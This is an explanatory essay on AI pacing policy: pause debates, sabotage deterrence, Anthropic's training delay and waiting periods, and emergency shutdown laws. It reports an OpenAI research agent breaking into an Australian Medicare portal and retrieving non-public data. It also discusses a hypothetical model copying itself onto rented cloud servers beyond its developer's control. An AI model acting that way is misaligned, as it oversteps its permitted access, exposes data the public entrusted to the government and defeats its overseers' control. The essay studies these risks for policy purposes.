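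Even people who agree that AI is moving too fast disagree about whether to pause it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He wants companies to slow down instead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the group would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

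Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose that racing brings a 20 per cent chance of losing control and a 5 per cent chance that a hostile state gets there first, while slowing down alone changes those chances to 5 and 25 per cent. Slowing down then lowers the first risk by 15 percentage points and raises the second by 20. Someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad will race, while someone who thinks losing control is twice as bad will slow down. If a treaty cut the risk of a hostile state getting there first from 25 to 10 per cent, both would slow down. A shorter timeline makes both dangers more pressing but doesn't by itself favour either policy. A campaigner who convinces a president that AI is an emergency therefore can't be sure whether the president will try to stop the race or win it.

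### What rivals would do about a crash programme

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object to a national race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government can't hide a project that needs giant data centres and many of the world's best researchers.
2. If the project succeeds, its rivals face permanent domination. If it loses control of the AI, they may die along with everyone else.
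3. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop it, by spying, by cyberattacks on the training runs or, in the end, by bombing the data centres.
4. A project meant to make the country safe could start a war.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments should deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. It calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

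The first three steps make a good case against any bid for dominance, including one by a private company. A rival would be just as frightened of a superintelligence that belonged to Google. Deterrence is less convincing, because rivals would have to know how close the project was, and satellites can't spot a better training method the way they can spot missile silos. If AI research speeds itself up, rivals might also have only weeks to notice and respond.

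The wartime model has another weakness when applied to AI. Aircraft factories in the 1940s mass-produced designs that engineers already knew how to build. The Manhattan Project is a closer parallel because its physicists faced an unsolved problem, but they could confirm that their bomb worked by testing it. Nobody has a comparable test to show that a superintelligence is under control, so extra money might produce the system much sooner than the means of controlling it.

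The public would probably consent to an AI race more readily than to a climate mobilization, because advocates of the race can point to China as an enemy, while climate campaigners have struggled to name one. Pointing to China also makes a joint halt harder to negotiate.

### Six weeks, or three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files someone would have to steal to run it, and that no incident prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he will extend the delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory in January.

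The AI Futures Project put the delay into its forecasting model and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed only pretraining, the initial stage of training, and its researchers kept working with the models they had. If the new model would have made them 6 per cent faster, going without it for 42 days would lose them 0.06 × 42, or about two and a half days of research.

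Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, since a company with a three-month lead gives up half of it by waiting six weeks, while the rest of the world gains a few days. The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold games faced similar incentives.

Anthropic could lose something by delaying, so its delay is not an empty gesture in the way that many council declarations were. Amodei did not present it mainly as a way to postpone dangerous AI. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay is worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives no later. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, although Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with roughly an employee's access.

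Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones, and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
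|---|---|---|
| Delay one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities | None given |
| Wait 14 days with each new model | About 2 weeks, for full automation of AI research | 37 days |
| Wait 60 days (Lifland: 60–90) with each new model | About 2 months, for full automation of AI research | 126 days |

The waits have a larger effect than the single delay because they apply to every new AI model and so add up. The two sets of estimates come from versions of the same model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Even 126 days is only about a third of a year, whereas Amodei hoped in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that pacing might provide "an extra year or two".

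Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. He thinks the driver should stop. Lifland is more favorable and says the 14-day wait is useful practice for longer ones, which is plausible if longer waits follow. But a small step can also reduce the pressure to take a bigger one, as with the farmers who took one precaution against global warming and then stopped. Critics can at least dispute a specific estimate, which the AI Futures Project published the day after Amodei's announcement, whereas years after many climate declarations nobody can say how much they cut emissions.

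### Powers prepared in advance

Amodei also wants governments to be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is weak. The fear of authoritarian misuse is most justified where judgements are contested, since a president could call a model dangerous because its developer had criticized him. The US energy emergency similarly rested on a loose definition of "emergency".

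A legislature can limit this danger by writing a narrow power before anyone needs it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting from concrete scenarios instead of forecasts. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without knowing how likely this is, a government can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what law would let that agency order a shutdown. Britain shows the risk of planning around one forecast. Pandemic influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its pandemic plans didn't anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

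Mengesha and colleagues listed 28 scenarios and 65 things a government might need to do, and rated 13 of the 65 in a pilot. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no realistic substitute, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. At most two people rated each item, and the group doesn't put much weight on the scores. Its main advice, which doesn't depend on them, is that governments should choose a lead institution for each type of crisis now and check that it has working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators. Governments built such networks only after the 2007–08 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic had started.

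A law for the escaped model might look like this:

- **Power:** the lead agency may order cloud companies to shut down a named system and keep the records.
- **Trigger:** two separate agencies certify that the system is running outside its developer's control.
- **Oversight:** a judge reviews the order within 48 hours, and a committee of the legislature sees the evidence.
- **Expiry:** the order lapses after 14 days, and the agency may renew it once. Only the legislature can extend it further.

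Without the limit on renewals, officials can extend a short-term power indefinitely, as they did with the Campbell coal plant. The trigger is the hardest part to write, because the order will come too late if certainty is required, but the agency can use a vague trigger against almost anyone. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave triggers out of their method and warn that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block action altogether.

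A 14-day order suits an incident, but a halt that might last for years would need an ordinary law or a treaty, for the same reasons that a thirty-year energy programme does. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask for the slowdown to begin, so people who disagree about when to use the tools can still support building them.

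### What followed the Medicare breach

Political scientists use "policy window" for a short period when a problem has public attention and a government is willing to act. Australia offers a recent test of whether an AI incident can open one. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, although OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The public learned of the breach in September. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologized to members of parliament.

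In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator, with penalties for companies that fail to report security incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the review suggested a new criminal offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The prime minister described the direct effects of the breach as minor, so an incident evidently doesn't have to be catastrophic to get a government's attention.

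But the push for regulation began before the breach. The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) reports that the government was already taking a harder line, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that it planned new AI laws from 2027. Ministers already had plans they could strengthen. That may be why attention led to proposals in Australia, while coverage of the companies' other breakouts that summer soon faded, but one country is too little evidence to be sure.

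The proposals are also not yet law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review only recommends that officials consider reporting requirements and sets no start date, although the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) makes the plan sound settled. By early December no statute had passed, but there was still an opportunity to pass one.

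Prompt reporting would also solve only part of the problem. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that 92 days passed between the breach and the day the prime minister's office heard of it:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it internally | Up to 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 |
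| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 |

A duty to report within three days of discovery would have cut about 26 of the 92 days. OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents better to shorten the first stage. The government was responsible for the last stage. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours.
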